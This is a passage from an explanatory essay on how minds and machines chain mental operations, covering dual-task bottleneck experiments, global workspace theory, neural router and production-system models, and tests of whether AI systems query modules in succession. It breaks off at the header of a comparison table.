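In a later experiment, reported in *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference*, Marti, King and Dehaene (2015) followed both tasks through their successive steps by combining MEG with pattern analysis, which picks out the activity belonging to each process. The two sequences ran in parallel for several hundred milliseconds. Beyond about 500 milliseconds they "repel each other", with the processes of task 1 becoming shorter and those of task 2 becoming longer or starting later. In the formula, C1 is fixed whatever else is waiting, so the shortening of task 1 is a departure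 from the model and not just noise. Marti, King and Dehaene called the serial model incomplete.

Their result helps explain why Sackur and Dehaene's participants began comparing the digit with five before they had finished adding two. If central operations can overlap for a while and then push each other apart, we would expect an early comparison, but nobody has yet followed a chained task through the brain this way.

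### Sharing, strategy and practice

The central stage may be able to serve two tasks at once, but more slowly. Tombu and Jolicœur (2003) worked out this possibility in *A central capacity sharing model of dual-task performance*, and it is hard to distinguish from a queue. In the example with *t* = 50, task 1 enters the central stage 100 milliseconds after stimulus 1. Task 2 is ready to enter at 150, when 50 of task 1's 200 milliseconds of work are done. If both tasks then proceed at half speed, task 1 finishes at 450. Task 2 has 50 milliseconds of work left, which now runs at full speed and finishes at 500. Its response follows at 600, or 550 milliseconds after stimulus 2, the same as in the queue.

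The difference is in the response time for task 1, which is 550 milliseconds with equal sharing and 400 with a queue. In Sigman and Dehaene's experiments, the interval did not affect the first response, which counts against equal sharing. The decoding results in *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* also contradict sharing, because the processes of task 1 became shorter, whereas giving up capacity should have lengthened them.

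However, experimenters usually tell participants to respond to task 1 first, and a person who could share capacity but gave all of it to task 1 would behave just like someone who had to queue the tasks. Averages can also hide differences between trials. *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* reports that people did the tasks strictly in turn on some trials and began task 2 before finishing task 1 on others, and that first response times depended on the pattern. Some overlap is compatible with a queue, because perception of stimulus 2 can always start early, but the simple queue model doesn't predict an effect on the first response.

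*Temporal dynamics of dual-task interference in the brain* (2025), a simulated driving experiment, found that a lane change was harder to decode from brain activity when it came soon after a tone task. This could mean that the lane change received only part of the available capacity. The result might also arise if the lane change had to wait for the tone task for a time that varied between trials, because activity that shifts in time is harder to decode.

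Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance*, denied that the bottleneck is built into the brain. They argued that people can make two decisions at once but hold the second one back to make sure they respond in the order the experimenter wants. If so, the delay should disappear when people have had some practice and are free to respond in any order. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) reported something close to this in *Virtually perfect time sharing in dual-task performance*. After moderate practice, at least some participants did a visual task with a manual response and an auditory task with a spoken response almost as well together as separately.

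This does not settle the matter, because the formula shows that a bottleneck can remain without causing any delay. Suppose practice shortens the central stage from 200 to 50 milliseconds in both tasks. At *t* = 50, task 1 leaves the central stage 100 + 50 − 50 = 100 milliseconds after stimulus 2, just when the person has identified that stimulus. Task 2 does not wait, although the central stage still serves only one task at a time. Even with simultaneous stimuli, the wait is only 50 milliseconds, and it disappears if stimulus 2 takes 50 milliseconds longer to identify.

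Practice might also create a direct route from stimulus to response that avoids the central stage. This would fit workspace theory, in which the workspace is reserved for combinations that the brain has not already wired up. But the explanation is hard to test, because whenever two tasks overlap perfectly, its defenders can say that one of them must have avoided the bottleneck. To test it, they would need to say in advance how much practice is enough. The disagreement matters less for chaining, because a person who combines familiar operations in a new order has not practised that combination, and the evidence for a queue is strongest for unpractised tasks.

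### The bottleneck, the workspace and consciousness

Workspace theorists claim that central processing is serial, that this serial stage is the global workspace, and that its content is what a person is conscious of. The refractory period supports the first claim, with the qualifications above, but by itself it doesn't support the other two. A device that only selected responses, one at a time, would produce the same delay without broadcasting anything.

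Researchers identify the central stage with the workspace because the delayed activity lies in the parietal and frontal regions where the theory puts the workspace, and because unrelated tasks compete for that stage. The location is weak evidence, since these regions take part in so much else. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance Activate Lateral Prefrontal Cortices* concerns limits that also appear when a task requires no choice between responses, so activity in lateral prefrontal cortex does not single out the central stage. Better evidence would show that whatever occupies the central stage becomes available to many other processors while it is there. Refractory-period experiments do not test this because they require only one response to each stimulus.

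The attentional blink is the main evidence that connects the central stage with consciousness, because people who miss the second target say they did not see it. In other experiments, which *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* discusses, people estimated their own response times and did not notice the refractory delay. This could be because a stimulus becomes conscious only when it reaches the central stage, so people are unaware of it while it waits. But people may also just be poor at timing one task while they are busy with another.

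Masked numbers are harder for workspace theory to explain. Sigman and Dehaene place the comparison of a number with 45 in the serial central stage, yet people can compare a digit with five without consciously seeing it. A workspace theorist could reasonably reply that the evidence from an unseen digit never reaches the decision boundary, and that a person becomes conscious of the result only when the evidence gets there. This reply gives up the simplest version of the theory, in which all the work of the serial stage is conscious. It keeps the claim that people are conscious of the stage's completed results, which a chain also passes from one operation to the next.

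### The Cogitate test

The largest direct test of the neuronal theory examined consciousness, not the queueing of mental operations. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) published it in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on predictions that would distinguish the theories, and researchers committed to neither ran the tests. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system causally affect one another, and its supporters expect the relevant network to be mainly at the back of the cortex.

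The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The consortium recorded their brain activity with fMRI, MEG or, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theorists had predicted that prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw. They also expected a brief burst of activity there, which they call ignition, each time an image appeared or disappeared, as the workspace updated its content.

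The consortium found information about the images in inferior frontal cortex, and synchronised activity between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what the image showed. But prefrontal cortex carried only limited information about some features that people could plainly see, and the burst when the image disappeared was mostly missing. The rival theory also failed an important test, because the sustained synchrony it predicted in the back of the cortex did not appear.

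Workspace theorists can reply that viewers may not attend to the moment an unimportant picture vanishes. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if they had said so before the results, when they accepted the prediction. The experiment also showed every image clearly, so it could not compare seen with unseen images, and much of the earlier evidence for the theory comes from that comparison.

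The test has almost no bearing on chaining. Participants watched for certain target images and pressed a button when one appeared. They had no second task to postpone and no intermediate result to pass on, so a different outcome would not have shown whether mental operations run one at a time. The missing burst is the most relevant finding, because a chain requires the workspace to replace one content with another, such as 21 with 42. But a disappearing picture provides no new result for an operation to use, and the workspace might update at each step of a calculation even if it doesn't update when the screen goes blank. Testing this would require recording brain activity at the moment when one intermediate result replaces another.

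## How an intermediate result reaches the next operation

When a person adds 2 to 4 and compares the result with 5, the 6 has to get from the processes that add to the processes that compare. In *Routing in the brain*, Graham (2014) defines routing as the control of the paths information can take across a network, and notes that researchers have studied it far less than single neurons or their wiring. A global workspace does not remove the need for routing, because a shared store that every module can read does not chain operations on its own.

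Suppose the workspace contains a 4, and three modules can read it: one adds two, one subtracts two, and one compares with five. If they all work at once, they produce 6, 2 and "smaller", and nothing in the workspace determines which result should replace the 4. If the adding module keeps working after writing 6, it will write 8 and then 10. A mechanism called the router therefore has to select which module reads the workspace, let its result in, and then give the next module its turn. Models of the router differ in what information it receives and in how much of the sequence the modellers wrote themselves.

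### A router for two separate tasks

To explain why people queue two unrelated tasks, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, simulated about 20,000 spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do. In their model, two sensory pathways lead to router neurons, which are divided into groups that each link one stimulus to one response. Separate task-setting neurons store the instructions.

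A group of router neurons accumulates evidence quickly only if its stimulus is present and the task-setting neurons support it. Without that support, it accumulates a little evidence but stays below the threshold. A group that reaches the threshold sets off a burst of activity in the motor neurons, which then inhibit the neurons involved so that the response does not repeat.

The task-setting neurons for the two tasks inhibit each other, so only one task can use the router at a time. A second stimulus still passes through the early sensory layers, and the last of these layers keeps it active until the router is free. Zylberberg and colleagues concluded that people do such tasks serially because a network that can connect almost any stimulus to any response has to suppress all the connections that the current task does not need. Their simulation had only two tasks, with separate neurons for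 each pairing of stimulus and response, so it shows that inhibition can produce a queue, but not that a more flexible network would need one.

The second stimulus can fade while it waits to be processed. When it was followed by a mask, the simulated network responded to it correctly on 49% of trials with 50 milliseconds between the two stimuli, and on 90% with 500 milliseconds. *The Brain's Router* also varied the first stimulus in simulations that kept the interval at 50 milliseconds. Strengthening the first stimulus by 10% shortened the first response from 396 to 318 milliseconds and raised correct responses to the second stimulus to 76%. Masking the first stimulus lengthened the first response to 869 milliseconds and reduced correct second responses to 26%. In this model, prolonging the first task causes more misses of the second stimulus. Spalek, Lagroix and Di Lollo doubt that this effect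 exists in people.

However, the model does not chain operations. As Chateau-Laurent (2020) pointed out in *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons*, it carries out only one routing command per task, from one region to another. The task ends once the network responds, and no result goes back for another operation to use.

### The human Turing machine

To turn a router into something that can run a sequence, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, borrowed an idea from cognitive psychology. A production is a rule with a condition and an action. Psychologists have built several large models of human thought out of productions, including Soar, EPIC and ACT-R, and have used ACT-R to simulate tasks from learning algebra to controlling air traffic. Three productions would be enough to add two to 4 and compare the result with five:

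| Condition: memory contains | Action |
|---|---|
| a digit and the goal "add" | add two, store the sum in place of the digit, change the goal to "compare" |
| a digit and the goal "compare" | compare it with five, store the outcome, change the goal to "respond" |
| an outcome and the goal "respond" | press the matching key |

A production system tests the conditions of all its rules against memory at the same time, but only one rule acts. Its action changes memory, and a different rule then applies, so the rules need no separate list to set their order. Turing's machine works in much the same way.

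In the neural version, sensory and memory neurons send evidence in parallel to many groups of neurons, each representing one production. The groups accumulate this evidence and inhibit one another until one reaches a threshold. The winning production then "ignites", and its effects can spread widely through the brain. It may start a movement, put something new into working memory, reactivate a dormant memory, or activate a specialised processor. The changed state of memory provides new evidence, and the groups compete again.

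Zylberberg and colleagues presented this as a synthesis of ACT-R and global neuronal workspace theory. The workspace theory had mostly explained how a single piece of information becomes conscious, while ACT-R described sequences of steps but not how neurons carry them out. The idea of accumulating neurons comes from research on simple decisions. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, some neurons in its parietal and frontal cortex fire faster and faster until the animal moves its eyes. In the 2011 theory, such neurons also select the next mental operation.

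One of its examples is a task with three patches of moving dots. If the dots in the central patch move up, the person must attend to the top patch, and if they move down, to the bottom patch. The person then looks left or right, depending on how the dots in that patch move. The first decision activates task-setting neurons, which strengthen the connections from the relevant patch to the neurons that accumulate evidence for "left" and "right". Connections from the other patches weaken but do not disappear, so some evidence can build up before the first decision is complete. The theory can therefore explain why people start comparing a digit with five before they have finished adding two.

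In the dots task, the first result changes which connections are effective, whereas in arithmetic it is the input to the next operation and a router has to deliver it. An example from actual recordings in monkeys is closer to arithmetic in this respect. The monkeys looked at a point on a screen, mentally followed a curve from that point to a red or green marker, and then searched for a larger disc of the same colour. The marker's colour is an intermediate result because the search cannot begin without it.

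Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most visual input, responded to the picture after 41 milliseconds. Their response to the correct curve strengthened at 192 milliseconds, and their response to the correct disc at 435. This is good evidence that one operation followed another and used its result. It doesn't show that productions selected the operations, because we can't tell from activity in the visual cortex what switched the monkey from following the curve to searching for the disc. A trained monkey might also run the whole sequence out of habit, whereas the theory is meant to explain how people put together new sequences.

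The theory predicts that each step takes 100 to 250 milliseconds and that a chain produces a series of brain waves like the P3, one for each ignition. The predicted step time is hard to reconcile with Sigman and Dehaene's estimate that the central stage of an easy number comparison takes about 550 milliseconds. A comparison may consist of several productions, but then it is not the elementary operation that the experiments on chaining assume. Zylberberg and colleagues described their theory as conceptual and left open how people learn a sequence of productions by trial and error and how the brain stores the intermediate results.

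### Counting from two to six

Two years later, *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) proposed an answer to the question about storage. A computer program can set a variable *x* to 5 and look up its value later. Its model does the same with pointers, which are groups of neurons that each stand for a variable. When a pointer is active at the same time as the neurons for 5, the connections between them quickly strengthen. Both groups can then fall silent, and the value remains stored in the connections for a few hundred milliseconds.

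To read the variable, the network activates the pointer and makes all the number neurons compete, and the strengthened connections bias the competition towards 5. The value is broadcast only when a production triggers this readout, which suggests how a person might hold "× 2 + 7" in mind while working on 4 + 17. The mechanism also creates its own bottleneck, because only one number can win at a time. If two variables both have numbers as values, the network has to read them one after the other.

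The researchers programmed the network to count from one number to another. In the run from 2 to 6, the variable Count starts at 2 and the variable End is set to 6. The network then loops through five productions. The table shows the first round.

| Production | What it does |
|---|---|
| PrepareNext | reads Count, which is 2, and activates a unit for the transition from 2 to 3 |
| IncrementCount | silences the number neurons so that the transition unit can activate 3, then binds Count to 3 |
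| ClearNext | switches off the transition unit |
| RetrieveEnd | reads End, which renews its fading connection to 6 |
| CheckEqual | activates both pointers to test whether they lead to the same number |

Since 3 is not 6, PrepareNext fires again. After four rounds Count reaches 6, and a production called Halt ends the run. The choice between Halt and another round depends on a result the network has just computed, so the same program works for any pair of starting and final numbers the network can represent.

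An earlier version combined PrepareNext and IncrementCount in a single production. The number neurons and the transition units were then active together, and the network ran through the numbers uncontrollably. Splitting the production in two solved the problem, because the transition unit could hold the next value while the network cleared the old one. This illustrates why a router must control when a module writes as well as which module writes.

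The run from 2 to 6 takes 21 productions, including Halt. At 100 to 250 milliseconds each, it would take 2.1 to 5.3 seconds, but most adults can silently count from two to six faster than that. The researchers suggest that when children learn to count in threes, they acquire new connections that take them directly from 1 to 4 to 7, so a sequence of operations becomes a single operation. Practice may have made adults' counting automatic in the same way, in which case the model describes a beginner better than an expert.

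The researchers also used the scheme to solve a puzzle in which coloured blocks stand in three columns and have to end up in one column in a given order. The productions direct visual searches, colour comparisons and block movements, so the scheme is not limited to numbers. But the researchers set all the parameters by hand and assumed that the order of the numbers was already stored in the network. The counting simulation also had no external noise, so it cannot test whether discrete steps keep errors from building up.

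### Adding and comparing with spiking neurons

Chateau-Laurent and colleagues modelled the add-and-compare task in 2020, and Chateau-Laurent's thesis from that year describes the model in detail. The model has processors for seeing, adding, subtracting, comparing and responding, all connected to a workspace. It represents digits as patterns of activity across many neurons. The router uses two kinds of production rule. "Get" rules let a processor's output into the workspace, and "Set" rules send the workspace's contents to a processor.

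When the digit is 4 and the task is to add two and compare, the sequence is:

1. Get Visual brings the 4 into the workspace.
2. Set Add sends the 4 to the adding processor.
3. Get Add brings the 6 into the workspace.
4. Set Compare sends the 6 to the comparing processor.
5. Get Compare brings "larger" into the workspace.
6. Set Motor sends "larger" to the motor processor, which responds.

Each rule's condition depends on the task and the rule that fired last. A Get rule also requires the processor to have output ready, so the router does not try to fetch a sum before the processor has computed it. A simulation of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, picks the rule whose condition has the most support. *Spaun*, a larger model with 2.3 million spiking neurons, also routes information through the basal ganglia. It can do several tasks in any order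 without rewiring, and it writes its answers with a simulated arm.

The 2020 model attributes the need for conscious perception to a difference between processors and the workspace. Activity in a processor fades and can reach another processor only if the two are directly connected. The workspace keeps its content active until a competitor exceeds it by a set margin, and the router can send that content to any processor. A digit that people do not consciously see might therefore influence a single operation through a direct connection. But the model has no direct connection from adding to comparing, so the sum can reach the comparing processor only through the workspace.

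This explanation depends on how the modellers chose to connect the processors. If adding were connected directly to comparing, the same model might chain operations on unseen digits. Chateau-Laurent did not simulate the experiment with unseen digits, and considered it enough to reproduce one with visible digits using an architecture compatible with the other results. The model shows that workspace theory can be made precise enough to simulate, but it provides no independent evidence that chaining requires consciousness.

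For the experiment with visible digits, Chateau-Laurent adjusted four parameters and a fixed delay to match people's median response times in 12 conditions. Sackur and Dehaene had shown their participants only 2, 4, 6 and 8, and sums wrapped around, so adding two to 8 gave 2. The table compares the resulting effects on response times.

| Effect on response time | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for chained tasks | 85 ms | 94 ms |
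| Extra time when the digit and the result are on opposite sides of five | 20 ms | 14 ms |
| Extra time for digits close to five in the simple comparison | 36 ms | 15 ms |

The model slows down when the digit and the result are on opposite sides of five because Chateau-Laurent gave it a direct connection from seeing to comparing for this purpose. People also make more errors in this case, but the model made more when the digit and the result were on the same side. Fitting the model to errors as well as response times did not fix this mismatch. The mismatch is a serious weakness because a comparison that starts with the wrong number should produce wrong answers as well as slow ones. Chateau-Laurent suggested that the cause might be the comparing processor, which had to be reset by hand before each trial.

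The thesis also tested much longer chains, in which the model repeatedly added one, using a separate adding processor for each step. The model completed 50 additions on 82% of trials when vectors of 128 numbers represented the digits, on 52% with 96 numbers, and on 4% with 64. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of *M* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*M*. The three results then correspond to success rates of about 99.6%, 98.7% and 93.8% for a single step. Even with clean intermediate results, a long chain is reliable only if steps very rarely fail outright.

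The model and the 2011 theory predict different brain activity. Each operation in the model takes two productions, a Set rule and a Get rule. According to the 2011 theory, every production that fires should produce a P3-like wave, so each operation should produce two. In the model, only a new item entering the workspace produces a wave, so each operation should produce one. Recordings from people doing a chained task could test these predictions.

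### Training the router

In the earlier networks, the modellers wrote the productions themselves. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen wanted a router that would learn the sequence of operations. The network's task was to add a number from 1 to 9 to a digit from 0 to 9 and give the last digit of the sum. An input module supplied the digit, an increment module added one, and an output module gave the answer. The network had no module for addition, so to add 3 to 2, the router had to load the 2, call the increment module three times and then call the output module.

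At each step, the network combines what the three modules deliver into the new contents of the workspace:

*W*_new = *a* · E_in(*X*) + *b* · *N* + *c* · E_out(*Y*).

*X* comes from the input module, *N* from the increment module and *Y* from the output module. The functions E_in and E_out translate from a module's format into that of the workspace. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are gates, which the router sets at each step. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so opening one gate fully closes the others. The increment and output modules read *W*_old, which is what was in the workspace one step earlier:

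*N* = inc(*b* · *W*_old) and *Y* = *c* · dec(*W*_old),

where inc adds one and dec translates from the workspace format into the output format. If each gate is either fully open or closed, the network adds 3 to 2 like this:

| Step | Open gate | Workspace after the step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | input | 2 | |
| 1 | increment | 3 | |
| 2 | increment | 4 | |
| 3 | increment | 5 | |
| 4 | output | 5 | 5 |

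Suppose there were no router and all three gates stayed at one third. By the same equations, the workspace would contain a 2 at a third of its normal strength after step 0. After step 1, it would contain a mixture of 2 and 3, each at one twenty-seventh of normal strength, because the increment module would write a 3 while the output module wrote the 2 back. There would be no usable intermediate result, even though the modules and the store were unchanged.

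The router was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward in an internal state. It received the number to add, and training rewarded it for getting the right answer on as many of 20 time steps as possible. In the simpler version of the model, each digit was represented by a one-hot code, which is ten numbers with a 1 in the position for that digit and 0 everywhere else. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed the increment module by hand to move the 1 along by one place, so only the router had to learn. It learned the intended sequence and reached 100% accuracy on the test. To add 9 to 0, for example, it opened the input gate once, the increment gate nine times in a row, and then the output gate. However, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen had chosen settings such as the size of the router by their effect on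 test accuracy, which makes the perfect score a little less impressive.

In the other version, the digit was a handwritten image from the standard MNIST dataset. The researchers first trained networks to translate images and digit labels into a common workspace format. They then trained the increment module, opening the gates in the correct order themselves so that the module only had to learn to add one. Finally, they held everything else fixed and trained the router. This version got 90.0% right. It often kept incrementing after giving its answer, but it did not send these later results to the output.

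To test whether the router had learned a procedure, they retrained the one-hot version with some of the numbers to add left out, then tested it on those numbers. For example, a router trained to add the numbers from 1 to 7 had to add 9. They compared it with an ordinary LSTM and a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The workspace model did significantly better than both in every test except the one where networks trained on 1 to 7 had to add 8. The other two got worse as the numbers went further beyond the training range.

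The activity inside the networks suggests why. The time the workspace model took to become confident rose linearly with the amount it had to add. Its state at one step of an addition resembled its state one step later when the number to add was larger by one, as we would expect if it were counting. The states of the LSTM and the transformer hardly changed over the 20 steps, which suggests that these models had memorised answers and gave them straight away.

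The workspace model had a considerable advantage, though, because it started with a module that could add one to any digit and could not solve the task without calling that module repeatedly. The LSTM and the transformer had to learn both the order of the digits and how to add. Training also rewarded early answers, which encouraged them to map the question directly to the sum. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen were already exploring training objectives that encourage several steps. A comparison with an LSTM that could also call the increment module would help separate the benefit of the workspace from the benefit of the module.

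The 2025 router receives the number to add but no information about what is in the workspace. It has learned how many times to call a module, but it cannot choose its next step based on an intermediate result. If someone replaced the 4 in the workspace with a 7 halfway through, the gates would still open in the same order. By contrast, the counting network of 2013 checks its current number against its target after every increment, and the router of the 2020 spiking model waits until a processor has a result. This limitation matters for whether the 2025 router queries its modules in the full sense. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest extending the router so that the content of the workspace can influence the gates.

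The comparison also has little bearing on large language models. The transformer had three layers, worked with vectors of 64 numbers, and learned only this task. It had to give the final sum at each of the 20 steps, without writing down intermediate sums or receiving its earlier answers as input. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen liken their workspace to an internal scratchpad, but they did not give the transformer a scratchpad.

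## What it means to query modules in succession

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's router calls the right modules in the right order, but the contents of the workspace have no influence on its choices. Whether it queries modules in succession depends on what the phrase means. The phrase comes from *Consciousness in AI*, a 2023 report in which Butlin, Long and colleagues turned several scientific theories of consciousness into indicators, properties that make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. Four indicators come from global workspace theory, and Schiavo, in *Mental (State) Breakdown*, explains them for general readers:

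- GWT-1: the system has several specialised modules that can work in parallel.
- GWT-2: it has a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck, and an attention mechanism that selects what gets in.
- GWT-3: the contents of the workspace are available to all modules.
- GWT-4: attention depends on the system's current state, so that the system can "use the workspace to query modules in succession to perform complex tasks".

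A later version of this work, in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, still derives computational indicators from neuroscientific theories. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions whether anyone can judge that a particular AI is conscious. GWT-4 matters for chaining as a description of a structure that a system may or may not have, and the objection doesn't affect that description.

### Why attention has to depend on the system's state

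A system could meet the other three indicators and still fail to put its operations in order, for instance if its workspace always admitted the strongest incoming signal. When a person adds two to a 4 on a screen and then compares the result with five, the screen shows the same 4 throughout. Only the person's internal state changes between the two operations, so whatever selects the next operation has to respond to that state.

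The 2023 report gives the example of planning a dinner party. The planner looks in the fridge, recalls past experience, imagines how the food will taste and decides what to cook. The contents of the fridge affect what is worth imagining next. The workspace would hold the goal, and perhaps short summaries of the planner's conclusions so far, while questions and answers pass between the modules.

One way to build this uses the same kind of attention as current language models. The system computes a vector *q*, the query, from the current contents of the workspace, and a vector *k* for each module. Module *i* then contributes to the next contents of the workspace with weight

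*w*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ).

The weights add up to 1, so modules compete. With only an adding and a comparing module, and matches (*q* · *k*) of 4 and 0, the adding module gets 98% of the weight. If the arrival of the 6 changes *q* so that the matches become 0 and 4, the comparing module gets 98%. If *q* depended only on the screen, the adding module would keep getting most of the weight.

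In this design, every module can read the workspace at all times. The system can therefore query a module by making information available to all modules and accepting the answer from the one that is relevant at that moment, without sending that module a private message.

State-dependent attention makes it possible to query modules in succession but does not guarantee it. According to the 2023 report, the system would also need suitable training to combine its modules usefully, and this training may be hard to devise. The succession requirement is easy to overlook. Schiavo's explanation of GWT-4, for instance, covers attention to new information, to the system's state and to its goals, but not the succession of queries. Dehaene and Naccache go further than GWT-4 and think that a system needs a model of its own capacities to route information flexibly, and that it must evaluate how likely its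 current states are to lead to its goal.

The word "state" is also ambiguous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, require that the state of the workspace influence which representations enter it. The 2023 report refers to the state of the system, which could include a step counter outside the workspace. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's router in effect keeps such a count, so it could meet the requirement on the broader reading but would fail it on the narrower one. The narrower reading is more useful for chaining, because a counter can't respond to an unexpected result.

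### Five parts that can be tested separately

On this reading, the successive-query condition combines five claims about a system:

| Part | Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Separate processors do different jobs. | Disable one and check that the others still work. |
| Store | A shared store of limited capacity holds the intermediate result. | Look for the result there, and see what happens when the system must hold more. |
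| Choice | The result and the goal determine which processor comes next. | Change the result and see whether a different processor takes over. |
| Use | That processor works with the result. | Change the result and see whether the output changes to match. |
| New orders | The cycle can repeat, in new orders for new tasks. | Set a task that needs familiar operations in an unfamiliar order. |

Modules need not be completely isolated from one another. *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026) calls processes modules if they work largely in isolation, without committing to a stricter definition. Likewise, the 2023 report does not require a module to be a separate component with a job assigned before training.

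The store can be more or less exclusive. In Baars's original model, as *Mind the gap* describes it, the specialised processes exchange information only through the workspace. Few real systems would meet this condition, since the brain has many direct connections between regions. The 2023 report requires only that the workspace hold less than the modules can hold together, without setting how much less.

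*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), a preprint, divides the theory differently, into six markers. Two of them, "persistence with controlled update" and "goal-modulated arbitration", roughly match store and choice. Another covers making information available, but none is named for using it. These are separate steps, because a processor may receive a result without doing anything with it.

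Choice and use are especially easy to confuse, because both make the output depend on the result. A task with a branch can separate them. Suppose a system has to add two to a digit, then double the result if it is larger than five and subtract one if it is not. From 4 it gets 6, and then 12. An experimenter now replaces the 6 in the store with a 3, before the next operation begins. There are four possible answers:

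| | The operation works on the new 3 | The operation works on the old 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 determines which operation comes next | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| The system doubles regardless | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |

An answer of 2 is evidence of both choice and use, but not proof, because a single processor might have learned the whole rule, "double large numbers and reduce small ones", as one operation. The experimenter would also have to show that one processor doubles and another subtracts.

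The five parts also distinguish successive queries from simpler things. A traffic light goes through its colours in sequence, but no stage computes a result for the next. Recurrence means that a system's output affects its later processing, as when a network repeatedly sharpens the same blurred image. This can happen with only one processor, so there is no choice of which processor to use next. Working memory holds information but does not have to lead to another operation. In trace conditioning, a test that Dehaene and Naccache propose adapting for AI, an animal learns to connect two stimuli separated by a second or two. It must remember the first until the second arrives, but it doesn't have to compute anything from the first and pass the result on. A fixed pipeline does pass results on, but always to the same next stage.

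### Telling use from mere delivery

If a system fails when its workspace is cut off, the workspace must have delivered something the system needed. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) points out that this leaves two possibilities. The receiving module may have combined the message with its own knowledge, or it may have only passed on an answer that another module had already worked out.

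To test how one module uses another's message, the researchers trained a small language model in which one module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is. The modules can communicate only through the workspace. In one example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers then replace the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the location module ignores the new message, the model will answer that the football is in the room. If it passes on the other story's answer, the model will say the kitchen. If it takes "Bill" from the message and looks up his location in the original story, the model will say the hospital.

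In four trained models, the inserted message produced the third kind of answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. He and Wu found that the message worked by changing which record the location module looked up. When they restored only the original lookup, the original output returned in all but one case.

Models with the same design can compute their answers differently. He and Wu trained two more models that differed only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question and failed without the workspace, but one passed on finished answers and the other combined the message with its own records. In another pair of models, a single module could read all the facts and did both lookups itself. Switching off everything the modules received from the workspace still left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. A diagram of a system's components therefore can't show that its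 modules use one another's results.

Switching off the workspace is also an unreliable test of whether the modules use it. When He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers without the workspace. Yet inserted messages still changed 76 and 134 answers in the way expected if the receiver was using them.

These models also show that a module can use a message even when the system doesn't choose which module to query. He and Wu fixed the routing so that every module always had the same weight, and the receiver still used the message. Even in their main models, the type of question determines which module answers. The intermediate result, "Bill", affects what that module looks up but not which module answers. This arguably satisfies the wording of GWT-4, since the module's attention to its records depends on the current state. But such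 a system can't respond to a surprising result by querying a different module, and that ability is much of the reason for having a workspace.

### Litmus tests for a serial stream

He and Wu's approach requires access to a system's internals. Nagarajan, in *Is Consciousness the Brain's Consistency Model?*, proposes testing systems from the outside with methods from computer architecture. When several processors share a memory, a consistency model specifies the order in which the others' changes may become visible to each processor. Architects use short programs called litmus tests to check whether a machine follows the model. Nagarajan compares the stream of consciousness to a serial history, a single order of events imposed on processors that work in parallel.

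One established litmus test, called message passing, resembles the problem of chaining. One processor writes some data and then sets a flag to show that the data are ready. Another processor reads the flag and then the data. Under a strict model, it must never read the new flag and then the old data, just as a comparison must not use the 4 once the 6 is ready. However, Nagarajan mentions this test only as an example from computing, and the two tests the paper sketches for consciousness measure other things.

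The test for unity gives a system two independent tasks, separately and then together in the same amount of time. It compares the quality of the work:

*R* = quality with both tasks / quality with one task.

*R* should be close to 1 if the system works in parallel and far below 1 if the tasks compete for a serial workspace. The test is a version of the dual-task experiments done on people. Nagarajan acknowledges that any serial bottleneck would produce a low *R*, even a mutex, a simple lock that lets only one program at a time use a resource.

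In a preliminary experiment, small language models worked on 15 coding tasks. *R* was 0.08 when they shared a workspace and 0.25 when they ran in parallel without one. Nagarajan describes this as exactly what the test predicts, but the test predicted about 1 for a parallel system. The paper attributes the lower figure to competition for computing resources, and a parallel control with the same computing power did score 1.0. Even so, an observer who saw only the 0.25 would have concluded that the parallel system had a serial bottleneck. A simple queue with time for only one of two equal tasks would finish that one and score about 0.5, so something besides waiting probably contributed to the shared workspace's score of 0.08.

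The other test concerns self-monitoring. A monitor examines the winning proposal in each round and can enter a rival proposal in the next, so its contribution depends on what the workspace has just broadcast, which is closer to a successive query. Across 67 coding tasks, the monitor helped most where the system did badly without it. Nagarajan fitted the line *R* = 2.60 − 1.66*W*, where *W* is the accuracy without the monitor's influence and *R* is now the accuracy with it divided by the accuracy without it. By this formula, the monitor lowers accuracy only when *W* is above about 96%. Chance could account for part of the slope. If *W* and the denominator of *R* come from the same runs, an unlucky run lowers *W* and raises *R*.

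Nagarajan presents the experiments as illustrations and says that a full set of tests has yet to be developed. Specifying a system by what it does is a good idea, and the branching task above could serve as a test for choice. But passing the unity test shows only that a system must delay some of its work.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the five parts to four systems that can all produce the right answer to a sum with several steps, or something like it.

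| System | Processors | Store | Choice | Use | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
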